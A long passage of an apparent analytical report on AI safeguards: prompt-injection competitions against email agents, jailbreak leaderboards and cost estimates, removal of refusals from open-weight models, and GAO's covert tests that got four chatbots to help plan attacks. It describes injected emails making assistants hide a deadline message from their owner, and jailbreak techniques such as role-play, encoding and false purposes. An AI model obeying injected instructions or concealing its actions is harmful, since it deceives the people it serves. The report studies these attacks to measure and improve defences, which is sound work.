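Every token in that sequence can affect the answer, including those from the shop. Markers show where an email begins, and training can teach a model to give less weight to commands that follow one. But like refusal, this is a learned tendency that suitable wording can overcome. A database program can send its command and a customer's details separately, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database stores it as a name instead of running it. Today's language models have no equivalent separation.

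The assistant also cannot ignore every instruction in an email. The colleague's message contains one too, and a summary that left out the Friday deadline would be useless. If the owner asks the assistant to deal with the emails instead of summarising them, it has to follow some of the instructions. It must judge which ones the owner would want it to follow, and the sender of a malicious email can word it to mislead the assistant.

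In one of the competition's scenarios, which involved a similar inbox, a fake marketing email told the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In a successful attack, the owner received a list of emails with no sign that anything was missing. The record of the assistant's actions would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such records are often too long for people to check.

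### How often injections succeed

The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. To count as a success, an attempt usually had to make the model both take the harmful action and conceal it in its reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, emphasises in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that every model failed at least once.

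A model with a low attack success rate per attempt can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Participants' attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. However, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to provoke. Real attackers seldom have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn. They add that even a low rate could matter because an agent may read thousands of outside items a day.

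These text attacks often carried over from one model to another, unlike the optimised images. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that beat the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks presented the exchange as a simulation and succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who breaks the strongest model therefore has a good chance against the others, although participants may have inflated this effect by adapting attacks that had worked elsewhere.

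Developers can retrain a model on injections that succeeded, but a larger collection does not necessarily protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment by three universities on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. One automated tool, PISmith, found 7,132 working injections, and another, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for being easy to hijack. At worst, the attacks hijacked 19 tasks after training on the larger collection and 11 after training on the smaller one. The difference is small, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern. The researchers think the tools mostly found a few tricks and reworded them.

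Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard injections then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. PromptGuard, a detection tool, blocked slightly more attacks in one test, but it discards every email it flags, and the agent using it completed only 16% of users' tasks.

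Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training needs to be backed up by safeguards in the system's design. For example, software could fix the list of permitted actions before the model opens any email. An assistant limited to summarising could not then mark a message as read, whatever instructions the message contained, though it could still write a misleading summary. This restriction is harder to apply when the right next step depends on the email's content.

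### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests covering 17 benchmarks. Its measure for prompt injection is the chance that an attacker compromises a model within 15 attacks. The 15 attacks are all different, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks |
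|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

The Kimi figure comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The others come from iAfrica, which also reports that Anthropic's models came close behind Google's and that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Google had done much worse in the earlier competition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest failure rate.

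The measure is stricter than a rate per attempt. If each attack succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

$$1-(1-p)^{15}$$

If 15 attacks were independent, a success rate of 0.5% per attempt would give about a 7% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 8.5% would give about 74%. Real attacks are not independent, because a model that resists one may resist similar ones as well. Still, the calculation shows why the difference between the tracker's 2.3% and the competition's 0.5% is not evidence that models have got worse. A determined adversary can also make many more than 15 attempts by sending a new email every day.

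Gray Swan (2026) says in its launch statement that it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control, but it also conducts private evaluations for AI developers. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among Gray Swan's customers. The company also sells software that blocks attacks, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own model still came last on prompt injection.

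Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests resemble their own use of a model.

Other tests give much higher failure rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. VentureBeat reports that in an Anthropic test with 129 environments, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but the tracker's 2.5% figure for that model suggests otherwise. Security companies have a commercial interest in high failure rates, but the tests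 also differ in their tasks, attackers and protections. The tracker is more useful for comparing models under one set of conditions than for predicting how often an attack will succeed in a particular office.

### How tools raise the stakes

The newsletter in the inbox example could only spoil a summary, because the assistant could only write summaries. If the assistant could also send email, an injection could make it forward the owner's correspondence. An injection could also make it buy something if it had a payment card, or delete files or install a program if it had permission to run code. The same model may be equally likely to be fooled in every case, so the damage depends largely on the permissions the owner has granted it. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes tests in which agents posted passwords on social media and erased a user's home directory.

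*FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that agents dealing with public channels encounter more untrusted material than those working inside an organisation. But internal assistants read outside mail too. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. One email could make Copilot send an outsider material from a victim's mail, files and chats, without the victim clicking on anything. OrcaRouter (2026), which sells protection against such attacks, describes EchoLeak as an actual theft of corporate data, but the disclosure alone shows only that theft was possible. OrcaRouter also describes a later flaw in which customer data left Copilot even after a safety mechanism had flagged the attack, so detection is of little use unless it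 also stops the action.

In health care, an assistant might read patients' records to help answer referral letters. A forged letter could contain an injected instruction to include another patient's history in the reply, and the assistant might follow it. Gray Swan's red-teaming already targets medical records, according to Forbes BiH. If the assistant can only write drafts, a clerk could notice the mistake before the reply goes out. An assistant that can also edit records could injure a patient by adding a false entry about an allergy.

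A financial agent can cause a loss without revealing any data. One of PromptArmor's test tasks is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. A prompt injection in a market report could tilt the recommendation towards a bond the attacker owns. If the agent only advises, a trader may spot the weak reasoning. An agent with permission to trade could place the order itself and push up the price, letting the attacker sell for more. OpenAI's dots ask the user to confirm each payment. This is sensible, but a user who relies on the agent's explanation may still confirm a bad purchase.

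Public offices face a further difficulty because they cannot refuse to read what strangers send them. If an agency uses an AI agent to sort grant applications, an applicant could hide an instruction in a supporting document telling the agent to recommend approval. The competition tested models on approval systems of this general sort. An official who reads the originals can correct an agent that only summarises applications, but if the agent also approves them, the money may go to the wrong applicant, and those who lost out may never learn why.

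## What it costs to break a safeguard, model by model

The tests described so far count successes in different ways, so a 2% success rate in one may reflect a weaker safeguard than a 5% rate in another. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, developers increasingly rely on safeguards but have no agreed way to judge whether they work or how they compare across models. Testers mostly measure safeguards by attack success rates, counts of universal jailbreaks, hours of expert work, and dollars.

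### What each measure counts

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests that succeed at least once. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests, ten times each, and gets 30 harmful answers. The rate per attempt is 3%, but the rate per request could be anywhere from 3%, if the same three requests succeeded every time, to 30%, if 30 different requests succeeded once each.

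A count of universal jailbreaks includes only attacks that somebody could reuse or sell, not single answers obtained by luck. The count depends heavily on the threshold for success. Anthropic's public tests required detailed answers to every one of eight or ten forbidden questions, whereas FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, requires success on three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A jailbreak that meets FAR.AI's threshold may still fail on the question an attacker most needs answered.

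Expert hours measure effort directly, but they vary with the expert. A tester who remembers a published jailbreak may finish in minutes, while one who has to invent a jailbreak may need all day. A dollar estimate can be compared with an attacker's budget, provided it includes everything the attacker would have to pay for.

### Why one success rate misleads

As with repeated prompt injections, persistence turns a low success rate into a high one. For an attack that works on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

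$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$$

This assumes that every attempt has the same 2% chance, whatever happened on the others. In practice some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Let $q$ be the chance of success on a particular request, and let $p$ be the average of $q$ over all requests. An attacker who picks a request at random and sends it $n$ times succeeds at least once with probability

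$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-q)^n\big]\;\le\;1-(1-p)^n$$

The inequality holds because extra vulnerability adds less to a request's chance of success when that chance is already high. So 64% is the highest success rate someone can reach by only resending the same text. In the extreme case, where one request in 50 always works and the rest never do, 50 attempts succeed no more often than one attempt does.

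Attackers who learn from each refusal can do better than the ceiling, because $q$ rises as they go. In May 2026 Cisco, which sells security products, published a test of 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on a low single-digit percentage of single prompts and nearly 25% of the longer attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The failure rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about 18% on single prompts and 73% on longer attacks, and the rates for Anthropic's Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%.

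Amazon's models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite failed relatively often on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate of all on longer attacks, at about 8%. A buyer who compared only single-prompt results would prefer Claude to Nova, but the results for longer attacks would reverse that choice. Since an attacker can use either method, the higher of a model's two failure rates is the better guide to its exposure.

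A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed on 88% of the longer attacks in its default mode. With reasoning mode on, which made it work through the request before answering, the rate fell by more than 40 percentage points. Help Net Security reports that the Cisco researchers found no public benchmark or model documentation that disclosed this kind of difference.

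Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's chemical or biological safeguards. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which it tested in November 2026, the chance was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical misuse. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of breaking the chemical safeguard at least once would be about 95% for Gemini 4 Neon and 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

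The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) merges four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common attacks. The index rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It suits a buyer who wants a single number, but two models could reach the same score with very different resistance to attack.

### From minutes to hours in AISI's tests

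The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. In May 2024 it reported that every model it had tested was highly vulnerable to simple attacks, which got answers to nearly all harmful requests. No claim that general would be true of the best-defended models now.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and over seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. AISI does not name the systems or their developers, so the figure doesn't show that any one company improved its safeguards 40-fold.

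Part of the difference is that the expert broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. Only the first attacker would therefore need seven hours, since anyone who copies the new jailbreak before the developer fixes it would need only minutes.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, including those with the strongest safeguards. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. In February 2026, AISI researchers reported that an automated attack could produce universal jailbreaks against some of the best-defended commercial systems. Hours of human work may therefore become a less useful measure of how hard a safeguard is to break.

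The improvement was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems. Breaking the same model's safeguards could take much longer for biological requests than for other harmful requests, partly because developers build some filters for a single subject. Within a subject, AISI found requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably better protected. AISI compared models' scores on graduate-level science questions with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their safeguards.

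### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI set out to compare companies directly by running the same attacks against each one's leading model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, nearly all from published research, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

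Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests to test the attacks, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions, reviewed by outside specialists, whose answers had little legitimate use. The other half stated a harmful aim more openly. Testing every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so they began with eight requests per domain and kept the attacks that succeeded on at least half. They tried those attacks on another 24 requests on the same terms, and tried the ones that passed again on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

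The final round took place in July 2026.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The expert's attacks were universal far more often than random ones. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of random attacks were universal, compared with about 75% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were under 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones (the rank correlation was 0.93), so the expert seems to have exploited known weak points more efficiently without finding new kinds.

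Timm and colleagues also tested three older models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains, and random search found more jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. On 600 answers that red-teamers had also labelled by hand, the graders reported a success in 2.3% of cases where there was none and missed 23.6% of the real successes. This suggests that the counts for Grok and Gemini are too low.

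The graders' misses matter most in biology, where the process found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models in the table. The graders missed a third of the successful biological answers in the labelled sample. If they missed a third for every attack, even a perfect biological jailbreak would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate probably varies between attacks, and the same process found ten biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks for the four models is weaker evidence of good safeguards than the zeros for Claude and GPT in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of successful answers.

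Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer should deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds reliably gets practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues set the standard at a level developers could reach with publicly described methods that their competitors already use, such as filtering inputs and outputs and monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity. They don't treat meeting the standard as proof of security, but they see failing it as proof that better engineering would have helped.

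Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did not meet that standard in July 2026. All four companies have since released newer models, so the table describes older versions and should not guide a purchase now. Gray Swan reports much lower single-attempt rates for Gemini 4 Neon, but they come from a different test and can't be used to measure how far Google has closed the gap.

### What the dollar figures include

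The $58 and $278 are what Timm and colleagues spent on running random attacks against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Multiplying each figure by that number gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who works through the candidates in random order, gives each a quick test and checks thoroughly only those that pass. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

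$$\text{cost}=\bar c\times\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\times\frac{N}{W}\times R$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average charge for one query, $K_1=8$ is the number of queries in the quick test, and $\bar s$ is the share of candidates that pass it. $K=103$ is the number of queries needed to confirm that an attack is reliable. That many queries give an 80% chance of recognising an attack that works 85% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. $N$ is the number of candidates and $W$ the number expected to pass both tests, so $N/W$ is roughly how many candidates the attacker has to try. $R$, which is at least 1, raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

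On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no jailbreak for either model in biology. Skipping the quick test would make the search roughly five to eleven times as expensive. When Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings, the dollar figures changed but the models stayed in the same order.

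The two estimates can give different weakest domains for the same model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, making cyber the model's cheapest domain to jailbreak. In the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok 4.5 failed, at $206, probably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar to one another. The announcement also says the $58 attack drew harmful information in every domain, but the full results for biology contradict this.

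Both estimates count only what the model's provider charges for queries. They leave out the labour of collecting 67 techniques and writing software to combine them, and the cost of replacing accounts that the provider closes. An attacker without FAR.AI's tools would pay considerably more than $58 for the first jailbreak, but someone who got a working one from a friend would pay nothing. The figures are therefore much more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend.

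How much the difference between these costs matters depends on the attacker. A curious teenager might not spend $278, but almost anyone seriously planning an attack could. A criminal group or a state could also afford $14,200.

### What no successes in 1,000 attacks shows

None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share $p$ of all possible combinations were universal, the chance of missing them all in 1,000 random draws would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

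$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

If the share were larger than 0.3%, there would have been at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 0.3% is a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the bound is close to $3/n$ for $n$ trials without a success.

The test cannot rule out that 0.3% of the 100 million combinations, or 300,000, are universal jailbreaks for either model. If the share were exactly 0.3%, an attacker drawing at random would need about 330 attempts on average to find one. The $14,200 floor is based on this kind of reasoning. It is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first draw.

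The same lower bound of $14,200 appears for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology, even though the companies charge different prices. It therefore reflects how long Timm and colleagues searched more than how strong each safeguard is, and it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim that robustness varied more than a hundredfold is based on the ratio of this lower bound to an average for Grok 4.5. That ratio is about 245, and the true one could be much higher.

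The 500 expert attacks do not support a similar bound. One person chose them, and they are not a random sample of what other experts might try. That person also had to spread them evenly over 23 basic approaches instead of refining the most promising one.

Above all, the 0.3% applies only to combinations of the techniques in the collection. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, in which the attacker or a program adjusts the prompt after seeing how the model responds. They consider these attacks especially effective against the best-defended models, but too expensive to run at that scale. AISI's experts could adapt their attacks as they worked. That may be why AISI found a jailbreak in every system it tested while FAR.AI found none in two of the models it tested, although the two organisations also tested different models.

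A model can also resist universal jailbreaks well and still give harmful answers fairly often. The Claude models that Cisco tested failed on 11% to 16% of longer attacks. That rate may matter to an attacker who needs a single answer, but one who needs help with a whole project will care more about finding a reusable jailbreak.

### Whether a refused attacker can go elsewhere

FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers who meet a refusal will probably try several other models, so everyone's security depends greatly on the weakest advanced models within reach. The argument is about substitution, and it can be written as a choice. An attacker picks the model $i$ with the highest value of

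$$v_i-c_i-d_iL$$

where $v_i$ is what the model's help is worth to the attacker, $c_i$ is the cost of getting past its safeguards, $d_i$ is the chance that using it leads to the attacker's arrest, and $L$ is how much the attacker would lose by it. If $v_i$ and $d_i$ were the same for every model, only $c_i$ would matter. Anthropic could then make Claude Fable 5 ten times as hard to break and protect nobody, because attackers would already be using Grok 4.5.

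Safeguards on the most advanced model provide real protection when no other model can give an attacker the same help. If ten models can give it, strong safeguards on nine of them achieve little, because the attacker can use the tenth. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks follows the same logic. It awards no points for capability when existing models or tools already do as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

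FAR.AI's results don't show whether a jailbroken Grok 4.5 would help an attacker as much as a jailbroken Claude Fable 5, because Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific, relevant and practical, but not whether they were accurate. Jailbreaks sometimes make a model less capable, as with the disguised attacks on Claude Opus 4. But Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which this loss of capability disappeared as models improved, so developers should not rely on it.

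An attacker who tries several companies' models in turn risks detection, because each refusal can leave a record and each company has a chance to notice. FAR.AI describes attackers as racing to find a vulnerable model before they give up or attract attention. But a careful attacker need not start with the best-defended model. Published rankings help buyers and put pressure on developers, but they also show attackers which models are easier to break.

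Extra effort deters people with weak motives most. Someone who asks an improper question on impulse may stop at the first refusal, even if another model would answer, so for them the safeguards on the most popular chatbot matter more than those on an obscure one. Someone who has spent weeks planning a bombing will probably not be put off by having to open another account. The ability to switch models is therefore a stronger objection to relying on safeguards to stop determined attackers, who are also the ones developers of weapons safeguards worry about most.

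The argument is stronger in some domains than in others. In cyber, chemistry, explosives, and radiological and nuclear weapons, FAR.AI found two leading models with weaker safeguards that an attacker could use instead of Claude or GPT. It found no such alternative in biology among the newest models, though the grading problem applies to that result. FAR.AI compared only closed models.

### Why open-weight models are harder to protect

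Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the filters, because they are separate programs. AISI reports that basic techniques also cheaply remove the trained refusals, as Qi and colleagues showed with small retraining runs. It also reports that developers cannot repair weaknesses in a model they no longer host.

For an open-weight model, $c_i$ is small and $d_i$ is close to zero because no company sees the conversation, so it can be an attacker's best option even if its help is somewhat less valuable. AISI adds that the least protected closed models took about as little time to break as open ones, so keeping a model closed protects it only if the developer uses the control this gives.

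Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write harmful requests and answer them in detail, so that they could list what a harmful answer should contain. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed ones often refused. The researchers could get detailed replies on all five subjects from an open model while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were refusing. This does not prove that the answers would work, because the outside specialists reviewed only the requests.

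Open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. Using outside data, AISI estimated the lag at four to eight months for models released up to October 2025, and found that it had narrowed over the previous two years. The estimate is for general ability, so the lag on a particular kind of task could be longer or shorter.

AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. If open models trail the best closed model by four to eight months on cyber tasks, as they do in general, they could complete tasks roughly 70% to 50% as long. If progress were faster, the same lag would mean a larger difference in ability.

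On these figures, safeguards on closed models cannot keep a dangerous ability out of reach permanently. Training a model to a given level also becomes cheaper over time, so more developers reach that level, including some with weak safeguards. AISI argues for strong safeguards on the leading models because they delay cheap, general access to the ability, and it mentions the term "adaptation buffer" for this delay. In that time, software companies could use the models to find and repair flaws in their programs before attackers can use the same models, and governments could strengthen other defences. The delay helps only if they do so, and a few months may be enough to repair a program but not to build a vaccine factory.

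Filtering dangerous material out of the training text would be a more lasting safeguard for open models, because a user could not switch it off. AISI has seen early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning harmful skills while leaving useful ones intact. It is still unclear how precisely developers can choose what to remove, and a determined user might be able to add the missing knowledge through further training.

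## Whether the help obtained makes an attacker more capable

Breaking a safeguard gets an attacker an answer, which may be wrong or may contain nothing new. Most of the tests described so far stop at the answer. To find out whether it helps, researchers try to measure uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using the model instead of the best alternative:

$$U=P(\text{success}\mid\text{model})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{best alternative})$$

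The best alternative might be a search engine, a textbook, a skilled friend or a different chatbot.

### How a forbidden answer can be useless

Suppose an attack requires information, materials and competent practical work, and the attacker has a separate chance of meeting each requirement. The numbers below are invented.

| What the chatbot adds | Information | Materials | Practical work | Overall chance | Uplift |
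|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (search engine only) | 90% | 20% | 10% | 1.8% | none |
| A forbidden answer that is also online | 90% | 20% | 10% | 1.8% | 0 |
| All the missing information | 100% | 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 0.2 points |
| Good coaching in the practical work | 90% | 20% | 30% | 5.4% | 3.6 points |

A red-teamer would record a successful jailbreak in the second row, but the attacker would have found the same facts on a web page. In the third row, even perfect information adds little because information was not the main obstacle. Coaching adds far more, and it might consist of ordinary advice on laboratory technique that no safeguard would block. Uplift can also be negative if a confident but wrong answer leads the attacker to try an approach that a textbook would have ruled out.

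A model's measured uplift depends on what it is compared with. If five chatbots all give the same dangerous help, each has zero uplift compared with the other four, although together they may have made attackers much more capable than they were before chatbots existed. Comparing a new model with existing ones suits a company deciding whether one more release makes things worse. A government that wants to know how far the danger has grown should compare today's situation with a world without such models.

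Uplift also describes the effect on a single attacker, while the number of successful attacks depends partly on how many people try. A chatbot that makes a plan look easy could lead more people to try without improving anyone's chances of success. None of the studies below measures this effect.

### GAO's covert tests

The best-known official test of what chatbots will give an attacker comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released in November 2026, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that GAO ran in spring 2026 without the companies' knowledge. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security and the economy.

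Investigators chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack with explosives and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes, so they could not give a platform the topic they expected it to handle worst. They tested each of the four platforms once. The published report does not say which platform produced which plan, and it withholds the prompts.

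All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these measures with common techniques, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists as role-play, encoded requests, false but legitimate-sounding purposes and gradual escalation. They obtained usable information from every platform in under 12 hours. In the grid scenario, both platforms deleted some of the information they had provided, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, but the investigators had already seen it.

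GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. It also found that one platform had put roads in the wrong place and another had overlooked a physical obstacle at the site, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. A plotter who visited the site could have found either mistake, as the investigators did, but a careless one might have missed it. Nobody carried out the plans, and GAO accepts that a real attack would also depend on factors beyond the information the platforms supplied.

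The tests, with one success per platform, show that in spring 2026 a patient and experienced team could get past the safeguards of all four chatbots. They are too few to show how often such a team would succeed. Even if each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time.

GAO's separate claim about uplift concerns speed. It concedes that the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet, but says the platforms completed in hours what could have taken weeks or months. It adds that the platforms could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily have turned up.

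Speed can raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a plotter has a 5% chance each week of losing heart or attracting the attention of the police. The chance of getting through ten weeks of planning is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

If a chatbot cut the planning to one day, the chance would be about 99%. With everything else unchanged, the plot as a whole would be about two thirds more likely to succeed. But a plotter still has to obtain materials and do the practical work, which take time and may be riskier than planning. The time saved also matters less to someone who would have been patient anyway.

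GAO measured the hours a team took to plan the attacks with a chatbot. No second team planned the same attacks without one, so the figure of weeks or months for doing that is only an estimate.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected in its reply that GAO had no baseline without a model and therefore no measure of uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO answered that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports.

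The objection is correct, but the answer is fair in that Hassan asked how people could misuse these tools, and a demonstration can show that. It cannot support the claim that chatbots saved weeks or months, which is the part of the report that bears most on danger. A proper test of that claim would give two groups the same task and the same number of hours, one with a chatbot and one with a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Researchers have made such comparisons for biological attacks, including in a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND and a 2025 study by Anthropic described below, but GAO did not make one for its two scenarios.

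Anthropic also called the results a snapshot, and said that four tests were too few to be statistically meaningful or to show which chatbot was safest. GAO agreed, so citing the report to show that one chatbot is safer than another misuses it. The design could hardly have produced a ranking, because both platforms in each scenario gave usable information, and a platform that resisted for longer might have had the harder topic.

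OpenAI asked which details in the plans came from ChatGPT. The investigators had assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to additional information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

That reply leaves unclear how much of the plan came from the investigators and how much from the chatbot, which matters a good deal for uplift. An experienced investigator knows which questions to ask, notices a bad answer and can fill a gap from memory. If the plan depended mostly on those skills, a beginner with the same chatbot might have ended up with a much worse one, so the test may overstate what a beginner could do in a day. However, the investigators spent less than 12 hours on each platform, and a real plotter could spend months, so the test may also understate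 what a determined group could do with more time.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected to GAO's use of paid accounts based in the United States. The company said that it moderates accounts differently according to risk and treats these as less risky than free or foreign ones. This might explain some leniency, but it is not very reassuring, because an attacker in the United States can also pay for a subscription.

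Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to CBS News. A model cannot verify a stated purpose, and Kevin Walsh of GAO made much the same point in an interview. But Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings, and Scripps News quotes its request for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Withholding the prompts from the public is sensible, but Anthropic would need them to fix the weakness.

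### OpenAI's replay on a newer model

All four companies said that their products had improved since the tests. Homeland Security News Wire lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model than Google's best at the time. OpenAI told reporters that the tests took place "months ago on an older version of ChatGPT", according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok*.

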